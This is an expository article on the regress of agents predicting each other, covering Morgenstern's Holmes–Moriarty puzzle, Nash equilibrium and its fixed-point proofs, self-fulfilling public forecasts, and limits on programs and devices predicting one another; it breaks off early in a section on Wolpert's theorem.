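# Fixed-point and recursive reasoning about agents that predict each other

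## Why agents that predict each other face a regress

When two agents each choose by predicting the other, neither can finish predicting first. Ann's best choice depends on what Bob will do, which depends on what he expects her to do, including what he thinks she expects of him. This unending chain of "I predict that you predict that I predict ..." is called a regress. One common response is to stop following the chain and look for a fixed point, which is a set of predictions that lead the agents to behave as predicted. The problem arises in game theory, decision theory and mathematical logic, and the agents may be traders, card players or computer programs that read each other's code.

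### Holmes and Moriarty

The best-known illustration of the regress comes from the economist Oskar Morgenstern's first book, *Wirtschaftsprognose* (1928), a study of economic forecasting. *Wrestling with Complexity* (2013), a chapter of Robert Leonard's history of game theory, opens with part of the passage. Morgenstern told the story again in a 1935 article on perfect foresight. *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017), a post by the economist David Glasner on the blog Uneasy Money, quotes that version at length.

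In Conan Doyle's story, Sherlock Holmes leaves London on the train for Dover, pursued by Professor Moriarty. Holmes has seen Moriarty at the station and expects him to hire a faster special train and wait at Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury and the special train rushes past. If Moriarty had been a little cleverer and had foreseen this, he would have stopped at Canterbury. Holmes, foreseeing that, would have stayed on to Dover, and Moriarty would have changed his plan again. Morgenstern remarked that with so much thinking, the two might never have acted at all, or the less clever man might have surrendered at Victoria Station, making the journey unnecessary.

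Morgenstern wrote that the chain of conjecture and counter-conjecture "can never be broken by an act of knowledge", only by an arbitrary decision. Even an arbitrary decision does not help, since an opponent with perfect foresight would foresee it too. He was arguing against economic theorists of the time, who described an economy in equilibrium as one in which everybody correctly foresees the future. The future of a market consists largely of what other people will do, so if perfect foresight on both sides leaves Holmes and Moriarty with no stable choice, adding more people can only make the problem worse. He concluded that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium are incompatible.

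The article brought Morgenstern invitations to speak in Vienna. At one of those talks, the mathematician Eduard Čech told him that John von Neumann had taken up similar questions in a 1928 paper, according to MacTutor's biography *Oskar Morgenstern*. Morgenstern was too busy to study the paper then. He met von Neumann at Princeton in 1939, and their joint book, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, came out in 1944 with a numerical answer to the puzzle. They concluded that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train pulls out, as quoted in Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*.

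### Three games and four definitions

Three small games show most of what can happen when players predict each other. In each game, two players simultaneously choose between two actions.

In *matching pennies* each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match, the second wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets nothing. Holmes and Moriarty play a version of this game with higher stakes, in which Moriarty wants to match and Holmes wants to mismatch. In the *prisoner's dilemma* each player cooperates or defects. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. In the *stag hunt* two hunters can catch a stag only if they hunt it together, and the stag is worth 4 to each. Either can catch a hare alone for a guaranteed 3, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0.

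| Game (first action, second action) | Both take the first action | Only player 1 takes the first action | Only player 2 takes the first action | Both take the second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies (heads, tails) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate, defect) | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt (stag, hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

*Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.*

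A *best response* is a choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff given the other players' choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the best response to either choice. In the stag hunt, the best response depends on what the other hunter is likely to do. If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4*p*, while hunting hare gives 3 regardless. Hunting stag is therefore a best response only when *p* is at least 3/4.

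A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's actions. In matching pennies, a player who tosses the coin instead of choosing a side plays heads and tails with probability 1/2 each. The opponent then wins half the time, whichever side he shows.

A *fixed point* is an input that a function returns unchanged. Here, the function takes a pair of actions, one for each player, and returns each player's best response to the other's action. In the stag hunt, (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are fixed points. The pair (stag, hare) is not, because the function returns (hare, stag). At (stag, stag), each hunter predicts that the other will hunt stag and hunts stag for that reason, so both predictions are correct.

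A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a profile of strategies (one for each player) in which each strategy is a best response to the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Nash equilibria are fixed points of the best-response function, which returns a set because a player can have several best responses. In matching pennies, for example, heads, tails and every mixture of them are equally good against a fair coin toss. A profile therefore counts as a fixed point if it is among the best responses to itself, as it is when both players toss fair coins.

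### Following the chain

In matching pennies, suppose the second player expects the first to play heads. She wants a mismatch, so she plays tails. The first player foresees this and plays tails as well. She foresees that and switches to heads, and he then switches to heads too. This is what she expected at the start, so the reasoning repeats every four steps. No pair of definite actions ends the cycle, because in every pair one player loses and would have won by choosing the other side of the coin.

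The same chain of expectations does no harm in the prisoner's dilemma, because at every link a player concludes that she should defect. In the stag hunt the chain is harmless but doesn't help a hunter choose. If she starts by guessing that the other will hunt stag, every level of reasoning supports stag, and if she starts by guessing hare, every level supports hare. The trouble for Morgenstern's travellers came from the chain's reversals rather than its length. In a game of pursuit the conclusion keeps reversing as the reasoning continues, so wherever it stops, one of the two has a reason to go on.

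### Programs that run each other

People stop reasoning about each other when they get tired or run out of time. Computer programs need not stop for such reasons, so the problem can be stated exactly. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a game of matching pennies between two Turing machines, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer. The first machine wins if the pennies match, and the second wins if they differ. Both have unlimited computing power and know the complete state of the world at the start, including each other's source code. Since the machines are deterministic, each will play either heads or tails. If the first will play heads and the second can predict this, the second will play tails. But if the first can predict that, it will play tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it will play heads. Assuming that the first will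 play tails leads to a contradiction in the same way.

Two programs can each reconstruct the other's source code without storing a full copy, which would seem to require each program to be longer than the other. A program can instead store a template with a gap in it and rebuild the complete text by filling the gap with the template. Logicians call this quining, and Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that two programs can refer to each other's code in this way.

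The obvious way to predict a program whose code you have is to run it. Suppose programs A and B both try to predict each other this way. A runs a copy of B, which runs a copy of A, which runs another copy of B, and so on. Every copy is waiting for an answer from the copy it started, so neither program halts. Faster hardware only lets them start more copies in the same time. Fallenstein and her co-authors quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who attributed the difficulty to the machines' double role as predictors and players. He argued that a universal Turing machine can predict what another machine will do, but cannot do so perfectly while also taking part in the game.

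The same loop arises in the prisoner's dilemma, where the players can do well together, so the conflict in matching pennies is not its cause. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that simulates its opponent and cooperates exactly if the opponent cooperates in the simulation. When two such programs meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent outcomes, but the programs reach neither because each is still running the other. The infinite loop is thus a defect of the method of prediction. Matching pennies has a further problem that no better method can fix, because no correct prediction exists as long as the players must choose definite actions.

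One could skip the simulation and search directly for outcomes that fit both programs' rules. Barasz and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal of this kind, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, and object that many interesting cases have several such outcomes, called fixed points, or none. A program that has to act needs a single answer, which the search doesn't provide in either case.

### Existence, attainment and value

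Much of the disagreement in this field comes from confusing three questions: whether a consistent set of predictions exists, whether the agents can reach it, and whether it is good for them.

Friedrich Hayek's reply to Morgenstern concerned the first two. In "Economics and Knowledge" (1937), an essay that Morgenstern's attack probably provoked, Hayek argued that correct foresight is what equilibrium means, not what causes it. Calling a set of plans an equilibrium means that the expectations behind them are mutually consistent and will turn out right, which doesn't imply that anyone has special powers of prediction. According to the Uneasy Money post, Morgenstern mistook a definition for a causal claim. The post then applies the distinction to the railway story. An equilibrium exists if Holmes and Moriarty can use mixed strategies. If they meet once and must pick a station outright, there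 is no equilibrium, and correct foresight is impossible for that reason, not because they think too much.

(Glasner ties the mixed strategy to *repeated* encounters between the two men. Game theorists commonly allow one in a single encounter as well, so the example is less bleak than his reading of it.)

Hayek's point seems right, but a definition of equilibrium does not explain how agents would reach one. Mark Buchanan, commenting on Glasner's post, objected that the concept then has virtually no relevance to real economies, where people want to know what actually happens. Glasner answered that an idealisation can still be a starting point for analysis, and that whether it helps depends on the problem, much as plane geometry is sometimes useful on a round earth. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it still takes a separate argument to show that agents would reach an equilibrium, even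 if one exists.

In the stag hunt, two pairs of predictions are consistent: both hunters expect stag, or both expect hare. The rules of the game don't determine which pair the hunters should expect. If one hunter chooses stag and the other chooses hare, the first catches nothing, even though each made the best choice given what they expected.

Correct predictions can leave players stuck with an outcome that is worse for both than another they could have reached. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. It has a consistent set of predictions that players can reach in a single step of reasoning, but each then gets 1 when both could have had 2. In the stag hunt, two hunters who correctly expect each other to hunt hare get 3 each instead of the 4 they would get by hunting stag together.

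### The main positions

In equilibrium theory, which follows von Neumann and Nash, players can randomise, and an equilibrium is a set of strategies that remain best responses when everyone knows them.

Some sceptics, Morgenstern being an early example, deny that two agents can each predict the other completely. For computer programs, they can appeal to a diagonal argument, a proof that takes any program meant to predict every agent and constructs an agent that does the opposite of what the program predicts for it.

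Programs cannot always predict each other's definite actions, so Fallenstein and colleagues have them predict probabilities instead. The programs do this with the help of a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. It answers whether a probability is above or below a given threshold, and may answer at random when the two are exactly equal.

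Barasz and colleagues work with *program games*, in which each player submits a program that reads the other programs before acting. Their programs search for a mathematical proof of what the opponent's program will do, rather than running it.

The regress ends if agents reason only to a finite depth. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that simulate their opponents but, at each level, have a small chance of acting without simulating further. That chance is enough to make two such programs halt with probability 1.

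## Equilibrium as a prediction that stays true when known

Suppose someone publishes a theory of how rational people play games, and every player has read it and expects the others to follow it. If the theory predicts that both players in matching pennies will show heads, the second player, who wants a mismatch, expects heads from the first and so shows tails. Her belief in the theory makes its prediction about her false. If the theory predicts that both players will choose by tossing a fair coin, neither can gain by doing anything else.

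The same argument works for any game. Suppose the theory assigns each player a strategy, but one player has a better response to the others' strategies than the one it assigns her. If she knows the theory and expects the others to follow it, she will, being rational, switch to the better response, and the theory will be wrong about her. A theory of rational play that everyone knows can therefore recommend only Nash equilibria. Nash argued along these lines in his 1950 doctoral thesis, assuming that a rational prediction is unique and that the players can work it out. Both assumptions are strong, and the stag hunt casts doubt on the first because it has several equilibria. Still, anyone who proposes a rival theory should explain why a player who had read it would not take advantage of it.

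That demand would be unreasonable if some games had no equilibrium. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if players can use mixed strategies.

### Nash's existence proof

The proof relies on L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem that every continuous function from a compact, convex set to itself has at least one fixed point. A function is continuous if its output never jumps when the input changes slightly. A set in ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edges, and convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

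*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates the one-dimensional case with a square that has the input along the bottom and the output up the side. A line drawn inside the square from the left edge to the right, without lifting the pencil, must touch the diagonal, where input and output are equal. The other conditions matter too. A quarter turn moves every point of a ring, which is not convex because of its hole. Halving changes every number in the set of numbers above 0 and up to 1, because the set excludes 0, the only number that halving leaves unchanged. *Economic Networks* (2022) counts the weakness of these conditions as an advantage of the theorem. The theorem's disadvantage is that it guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that it is unique or stable.

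Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply directly to the best-response function, because that function returns a set of strategies. Nash's first proof used an extension that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941 for rules that return a set of points for each input, called correspondences. Each set must be non-empty and convex, and the rule must have a closed graph. This means that if a series of inputs approaches a limit, and outputs taken from their sets also approach a limit, the limiting output belongs to the set for the limiting input. *A few good choices* (2025) states this last condition as upper hemicontinuity, which is equivalent here. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some point belongs to the set the rule returns for it.

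In matching pennies, let *p* be the probability that the first player shows heads and *q* the probability that the second does. A mixed profile is then a point (*p*, *q*) in a square with sides of length 1, which is compact and convex. The first player's best response is heads if *q* is above 1/2, tails if it is below, and any mixture if it is exactly 1/2. The second player's best response is tails if *p* is above 1/2, heads if it is below, and any mixture if it is exactly 1/2.

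These sets meet Kakutani's conditions, for reasons that apply to every finite game:

- They are never empty, because in a finite list of actions at least one does best.
- They are convex, because a mixture's expected payoff is the weighted average of the payoffs of its parts, so mixing two best responses gives another.
- The graph is closed, because expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities. If heads is the first player's best response at *q* = 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, it cannot be worse than tails at 0.5.

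A fixed point therefore exists, and in matching pennies it is (1/2, 1/2).

Changing what the players do at a tie shows why the proof needs both convexity and a closed graph. Suppose that at a tie they may choose either side of the coin but may not mix. The graph is still closed, but the set {heads, tails} is not convex, and the game no longer has a fixed point. Now suppose instead that the first player always breaks ties with heads and the second with tails. Each response set is a single point, and so convex, but the graph is not closed, because the first player's response is tails for every *q* below 1/2 but heads at 1/2. Again there is no fixed point.

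If the players may use only definite actions, only the four corners of the square remain, and the players are back in their four-step cycle. Nash's theorem no longer guarantees an equilibrium under this restriction, though some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, still have equilibria in definite actions. Games with infinitely many actions may also lack an equilibrium. For example, if two players each name a number and the larger number wins, the loser could always have named a larger one.

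In 1951 Nash gave a second proof that needs only Brouwer's theorem. He defined a continuous function that adds to each action's probability any gain the player would get by switching to that action from her current mixture, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If both players of matching pennies show heads for certain, the second player would gain 1 by switching to tails, so the function moves her to heads and tails with probability 1/2 each. At a fixed point no action offers a gain. At least one action in a player's mixture does no better than the mixture as a whole, so its gain is zero. If any other action offered a gain, the rescaling would lower the first action's probability, and the profile would not be a fixed point.

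*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) gives a shorter proof, using a theorem that its appendix shows is equivalent to Brouwer's. By this theorem, for any continuous function *f* from a compact, convex set *C* to vectors of the same dimension, there is a point *y* in *C* such that *f*(*y*) · (*c* − *y*) is at most 0 for every *c* in *C*. If *f* lists the expected payoff of every action against the other players' mixtures, the inequality means that no player can gain by changing her mixture, so *y* is a Nash equilibrium. In a symmetric game, the same method gives an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy. In the stag hunt, this could be both hunters choosing stag, both choosing hare, or each choosing stag with probability 3/4, and the theorem does not determine which.

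### The odds on Holmes

In 1928 von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which shows that optimal strategies exist for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In 1953 he rejected the claim that the French mathematician Émile Borel had founded game theory, because Borel had failed to prove the theorem. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, describes that dispute and reprints the solution of the railway puzzle from von Neumann and Morgenstern's book.

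They gave Moriarty 100 for catching Holmes at either station. If Holmes reaches Dover while Moriarty waits at Canterbury, Holmes can leave for the Continent, and Moriarty gets −50. If Holmes gets off at Canterbury and Moriarty goes on to Dover, Holmes is safe for now but still in England, and Moriarty gets 0. Holmes wants to minimize Moriarty's payoff.

If Holmes goes to Dover with probability *h*, Moriarty can expect 100*h* from going to Dover and −50*h* + 100(1 − *h*) from stopping at Canterbury. These are equal when *h* is 0.4, at 40 each. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability *m*, he can expect 100*m* − 50(1 − *m*) when Holmes goes to Dover and 100(1 − *m*) when Holmes gets off at Canterbury. These are equal when *m* is 0.6, again at 40 each.

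| Moriarty's station | Holmes's station | Moriarty's payoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dover | Dover | 100 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| Canterbury | Canterbury | 100 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| Canterbury | Dover | −50 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| Dover | Canterbury | 0 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

Holmes and Moriarty meet with probability 0.48. This figure depends on the payoffs, which Scientific American calls subjective. If Moriarty's payoff from Holmes's escape to the Continent were −100 instead of −50, they would meet with probability 4/9, or about 0.44.

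Mixing limits how much a player can lose by being predicted. If Holmes definitely goes to one station and Moriarty knows it, Moriarty gets 100. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability 0.4, Moriarty can expect only 40, even if he knows that probability. Likewise, Moriarty can expect 40 from his own mixture whatever Holmes does, whereas no definite choice guarantees him more than 0. This answers Morgenstern's argument about perfect foresight, but only by limiting Moriarty's foresight to Holmes's probabilities, because if he could also foresee the result of the draw, he would catch and kill Holmes.

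In a footnote, von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that Conan Doyle had each man take the station that their solution made more likely for him. Holmes therefore escapes completely, although the odds favour Moriarty. Carter objects to the footnote's description of Holmes as "48% dead", because Holmes will either live or die, and a 48% risk before the journey gives him no reason to call it off. The phrase was probably a joke, but the theory does predict only the odds, and the story is consistent with them.

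### Forecasts that come true when published

Morgenstern had also argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes what people do and so makes itself wrong. Two papers answered him in 1954 using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) dealt with prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with elections. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions from public ones, which can change the outcome. If the outcome is a continuous function of the published forecast, and both lie between fixed limits, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published.

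Suppose a candidate loses support when she appears to be ahead, so that a forecast *p* produces a vote share of 0.75 − 0.3*p*. A forecast of 50% produces a vote of 60%, and a forecast of 60% produces 57%. The forecast that comes true solves *p* = 0.75 − 0.3*p*, which gives 0.75/1.3, or about 0.577. The pollster can publish 57.7% and be right, even though publishing the forecast reduces her vote share.

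A pollster who knows how voters will react can calculate this number and publish it once, without trial and error. The philosopher Roger Buck read the theorem differently in 1963, as a claim about forecasts that are corrected repeatedly until they match the public's behavior. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this reading a tempting mistake. In the example above, repeated correction would also work, because each round shrinks the error to 0.3 times its previous size. But if the vote were 1 − *p*, a pollster who started at 40% would alternate between 40% and 60% forever, even though a forecast of 50% would have been right.

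Machine learning has a similar problem when a model's predictions change the data, as when a traffic service reports a clear road and drivers fill it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. They present a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues (2020) that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ how sharply the loss (the measure of error) curves as the model changes, and β how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. A stable model is not necessarily the best one available, because another model might make the data easier to predict.

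Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction function in advance, including how far people will believe the forecast, and so may never find a correct one. His own model separates "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do (as in traffic jams), from "trackers", who do the same (as in bank runs). With a significant share of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe the public forecast. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast can exist even where a correct private one does not.

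The theorem also depends on continuity. Suppose voters give a candidate 40% whenever the forecast is at least 50%, and 60% otherwise. Every announced number is then wrong. Choosing the number at random does not help, because voters react to the number they hear. If a pollster tosses a coin to choose between announcing 45% and 55%, the vote is 60% after the first forecast and 40% after the second. The average forecast equals the average vote, but each forecast is still wrong. Randomising works in matching pennies because the opponent has to move without seeing the result of the toss.

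Making the jump gradual restores a correct forecast, but a small change in the forecast still moves the vote much more. If the vote falls steadily from 60% to 40% as the forecast rises from 49% to 51%, a forecast of 50% comes true, but a forecast of 50.1% produces a vote of 49%. Whether real publics react smoothly is an empirical question that the theorem cannot settle. Henshel (1995), in *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem*, criticised the result on social-psychological grounds. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), such critics think that continuous reactions conflict with what is known of social behaviour, and that the theorem therefore hardly ever applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of exchange under uncertainty and found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct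 public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon was not entitled to use continuous variables, because an electorate is finite and votes come in whole numbers, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply. Aubert also thought the proof redundant, since experience already shows that a published election forecast can come true. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argued that Simon's proof rests mainly on its assumptions about society, not on the mathematics. Simon replied in the same issue of the journal *Inquiry* and returned to the subject in 1997.

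Aubert was right about the theorem, but most of his objection disappears if the forecast only has to be approximately right. Suppose that adding one vote to the forecast never changes the result by more than one vote. The result cannot be below a forecast of zero or above a forecast of every vote. So as the forecast rises one vote at a time, there must be a step where the result goes from at least the forecast to at most the forecast. The gap between them changes by at most two votes in that step, so one of the two forecasts is within one vote of the result it produces. With 1,000 voters and the reaction in the first example, a forecast of 577 gives 576.9, which rounds to 577. Approximation still fails in the example with a jump at 50%, however many voters there are.

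The cosmologist John Barrow repeated the objection in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". That is true of a single player's definite choice, which is not averaged over a large electorate. Nash's proof avoids the objection by applying the theorem to the probabilities of choices, which vary continuously.

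### The indifference objection

If Holmes goes to Dover with probability 0.4, Moriarty can expect 40 from Dover, Canterbury or any mixture of the two, so he has no reason either to abandon his equilibrium probability of 0.6 or to adopt it. The argument from a publicly known theory shows only that rational players would not want to leave an equilibrium, not that they have a reason to randomise in the required proportions.

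The proportions look even stranger in a game that is not purely competitive. Rasmusen (2005) analyses a government that decides whether to aid a pauper, who decides whether to work. With aid, the pauper gets 2 for working and 3 for idling; without it, he gets 1 for working and 0 for idling. In equilibrium he works with probability 0.2, so the government does equally well whether it gives aid always, never or with any probability in between. Yet it must give aid with probability 1/2, because only that makes the pauper indifferent between working and idling.

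One reply is that mixing protects a player in a purely competitive game. Moriarty's mixture guarantees him an expected payoff of 40, whereas going to Dover for certain could leave him with 0 if Holmes guessed it. This is a good reason to mix for a player who fears being predicted, but it doesn't apply to Rasmusen's pauper. He can guarantee himself at least 1 by always working, while his equilibrium mixture gives him an expected payoff of only 0.2 if he gets no aid.

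A more general reply is that the probabilities describe what each player believes about the other, so neither needs to choose at random. Moriarty thinks it 40% likely that Holmes will go to Dover, and Holmes thinks it 60% likely that Moriarty will. Given these beliefs, both stations look equally good to each man, so whichever he picks is a best response. The equilibrium consists of the two beliefs, each of which gives positive probability only to actions that are best responses for the other man.

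This answers the objection, since no player has to choose the required proportions, but the theory no longer predicts what either man will do. It also doesn't explain why their beliefs should settle on 0.4 and 0.6, which requires further assumptions about what the players know about each other. The interpretation works only while each man is uncertain about what the other will do. If Moriarty could work out for certain which station Holmes would choose, his belief would be 0 or 1 instead of 0.4, and he would go to the same station.

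## The limits of exact prediction between programs

Sceptics about exact prediction argue that some uncertainty like that between Holmes and Moriarty is unavoidable. Morgenstern had only that story to support his doubts, but sceptics can now use a proof from the theory of computation. If players are computer programs, or physical systems of any kind, no player can work out for certain what every possible opponent will do. A theory of games that gives rational players this ability therefore describes agents that cannot exist, however much memory or speed they have.

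### The diagonal argument

Consider programs that play heads or tails. Suppose someone has written a program, Predict, that takes the source code of any program and outputs "heads", "tails" or "neither". "Neither" covers programs that never halt or that produce some other output. Suppose also that Predict always halts and is always right. The same programmer can then write another program, Contrary, which works as follows:

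1. Contrary rebuilds its own source code by quining.
2. It runs Predict on that code.
3. If Predict outputs "heads", Contrary plays tails. If Predict outputs anything else, Contrary plays heads.

Because Predict always halts, Contrary also halts and plays one side of the coin. Contrary plays tails if Predict outputs "heads" for it, and heads if Predict outputs "tails" or "neither". Predict is wrong in every case, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right, so no program like Predict can exist.

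Matching pennies gives a player good reason to behave like Contrary. In this game, the matcher wants the coins to match and the mismatcher wants them to differ. If the matcher will run Predict on the mismatcher's code and play the output, the mismatcher's best response is to run Predict on her own code and play the opposite.

The proof depends on the assumption that Predict always halts. Without it, Predict could run whatever program it receives. Given Contrary, it would enter the endless loop of mutual simulation and never make a prediction, so it would never make a wrong one.

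More powerful machines do not solve the problem. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts. A machine with this oracle could predict every ordinary program by checking that it halts and then running it. But an opponent of equal ability also has the oracle, so it is not an ordinary program. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that a machine with a halting oracle cannot in general predict another machine with one. A machine with a stronger oracle could predict every machine that uses the first, but not every machine that uses the stronger one, because a new version of Contrary appears at each level.

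Finite automata, which are much weaker than Turing machines because their memory is fixed and limited, have a related problem. Nachbar and Zame note in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that in repeated games, every strategy an automaton can carry out has a best response that some automaton can also carry out. A Turing machine can always find that best response, but there may be no automaton that can.

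### Scriven's unpredictable chooser

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven applied similar reasoning to people. He described a chooser who would rather prove a predictor wrong than get the best of the options in front of her. She is rational, free to take any option, and has all the information the predictor has about her. She also has time to work out what it implies before she must choose. If the information implied that she would take a particular option, she would work this out and take a different one, so the information would have implied something false. If the information is true, it therefore implies no prediction of her choice.

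Scriven's argument goes further than the familiar point that a published forecast can defeat itself. His predictor fails even if he keeps his forecast secret, because the chooser can reconstruct it. Reversing his first answer doesn't help, because she duplicates whatever prediction he ends with, however many times he reverses it. An onlooker who has information she lacks might still predict her choice, but if she knows what he knows, she can try to defeat his prediction too. Scriven calculated that the number of predictors she can defeat is at most one less than the number of options she has, because each prediction rules out one option for her.

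Scriven proposed an experiment on himself to answer the objection that a complete description of the chooser would show that she could not defy the right prediction. A predictor guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. In any one round, an omniscient predictor might have named the other side, but the chance that ten random guesses all differed from the omniscient prediction is 1 in 1,024. He added that a computer could easily be given the same motive to defy predictions. He concluded that determinism, if true, does not make every system predictable, even though one could explain the choice exactly afterward.

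In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, David Lewis and Jane Richardson (1966) found a hidden assumption in this argument, that the predictor and the avoider (their name for the chooser) can both finish their calculations. They allowed both perfect knowledge and perfect reasoning, and asked how much calculation each would need. The predictor has to calculate what the avoider will do, including her calculations about him. She has to duplicate his calculation and then act on it. Suppose each needs one more step than the other has. If he has 1,000 steps, she needs 1,001, but if she has 1,001, he needs 1,002. No pair of limits lets both finish.

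Lewis and Richardson called the assumption that a predictor and an avoider can both finish their calculations the Compatibility Premise. They saw no reason to accept it, and took Scriven's argument as a proof that it is false. If only the predictor finishes, his prediction is right, because the avoider never learns what to defy. If the predictor does not finish, he has to guess. So for any predictor there could be an avoider who defeats him, but it does not follow that there could be a single avoider whom no predictor could predict, which is what Scriven wanted to show.

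The diagonal argument has the same limitation. Contrary is unpredictable only for the version of Predict that it contains, and it runs slightly longer than that version. Contrary halts and plays a definite side, so if that side is tails, a one-line program that always outputs "tails" predicts it correctly.

Scriven could reply that the avoider has no time limit, so she always waits until she has duplicated the prediction or found that the predictor cannot finish. Lewis and Richardson answered that the predictor could then have no limit either. If either the predictor or the avoider ever finished, the other eventually could too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson denied is possible even in principle.

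Lewis and Richardson's argument seems a good defence of the claim that every finite agent is predictable by someone. But it saves prediction in one direction by giving up mutual prediction. It therefore doesn't support a theory in which two players with opposed interests predict each other, because both players would have to finish their predictions.

### Best responses to every machine

In the game theory paper *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) imagined Turing machines that exchange their Gödel numbers before play. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a machine's complete design, so each machine has a full description of its opponent. He thought that a machine could not predict perfectly and play at the same time, so he called perfect rationality "an unattainable ideal".

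That conclusion depends on the game. *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Rubinstein, 1998) shows this by asking whether one machine can best-respond to every machine it might meet. Each machine receives the other's code and outputs an action. If a machine never halts, or its output is not an available action, its player takes a default action that the rules specify. This rule is necessary when machines are the players, although ordinary descriptions of games omit it.

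In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same action, *a* or *b*, but one prefers that both choose *a* and the other that both choose *b*. Suppose that each player takes *b* by default if their machine never halts. Rubinstein describes a machine that finds its own code in a list of all machines, runs the opponent's machine on that code and copies the result. If the opponent's machine halts with *a* or *b*, the actions match. If it never halts, neither does the copier, so both players take *b* and their actions still match. The copier therefore predicts every opponent that halts, even though it is itself taking part in the game, which contradicts Binmore's general claim. It cannot report that an opponent will never halt, but it doesn't need to in this game. More generally, each player has a machine that always best-responds whenever the two default actions form a Nash equilibrium.

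The method fails in another of Rubinstein's games, in which the default is again *b* for both:

| | Player 2 plays *a* | Player 2 plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays *a* | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 plays *b* | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 plays *c* | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

*Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.*

For player 1, *b* is never a best response, because *a* always gives him a higher payoff. A machine that always best-responds for him must therefore always halt, and must output *a* if player 2 will play *a* and *c* if she will play *b*. But player 2 can use a machine that runs player 1's machine with her machine's code as input, then plays *b* if the result is *a* and *a* if the result is *c*, so his machine fails to best-respond whatever it does.

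In matching pennies, which player can be perfectly rational depends on an arbitrary rule about programs that never halt. Suppose the default for such programs is heads for the matcher and tails for the mismatcher. The mismatcher can use a machine that runs the matcher's machine on her machine's code and plays the opposite side. If his machine halts, the coins differ. If it does not, hers does not halt either, and the defaults differ. Her machine is therefore a best response to every machine, and he has no such machine, since he always loses to hers. If both defaults are heads, he has the advantage instead.

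Rubinstein also constructs a machine that no opponent predicts correctly. It gives the opponent's machine its own code as input, runs that machine, and changes the answer. This is, in effect, the avoider without a time limit. If the opponent's machine never halts, neither does the avoiding machine, an outcome that Lewis and Richardson refused to accept.

### Wolpert's theorem on physical devices

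*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) studies prediction without assuming that the predictors are computer programs. It defines a device by its setup and its yes-or-no conclusion, both of which are facts about the history of the universe containing the device. The setup includes the question and any information or program the device receives. A device "weakly infers" a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. To infer another device's conclusion, it must therefore have one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will the other conclude yes?" and another that guarantees a correct answer to "Will the other conclude no?"

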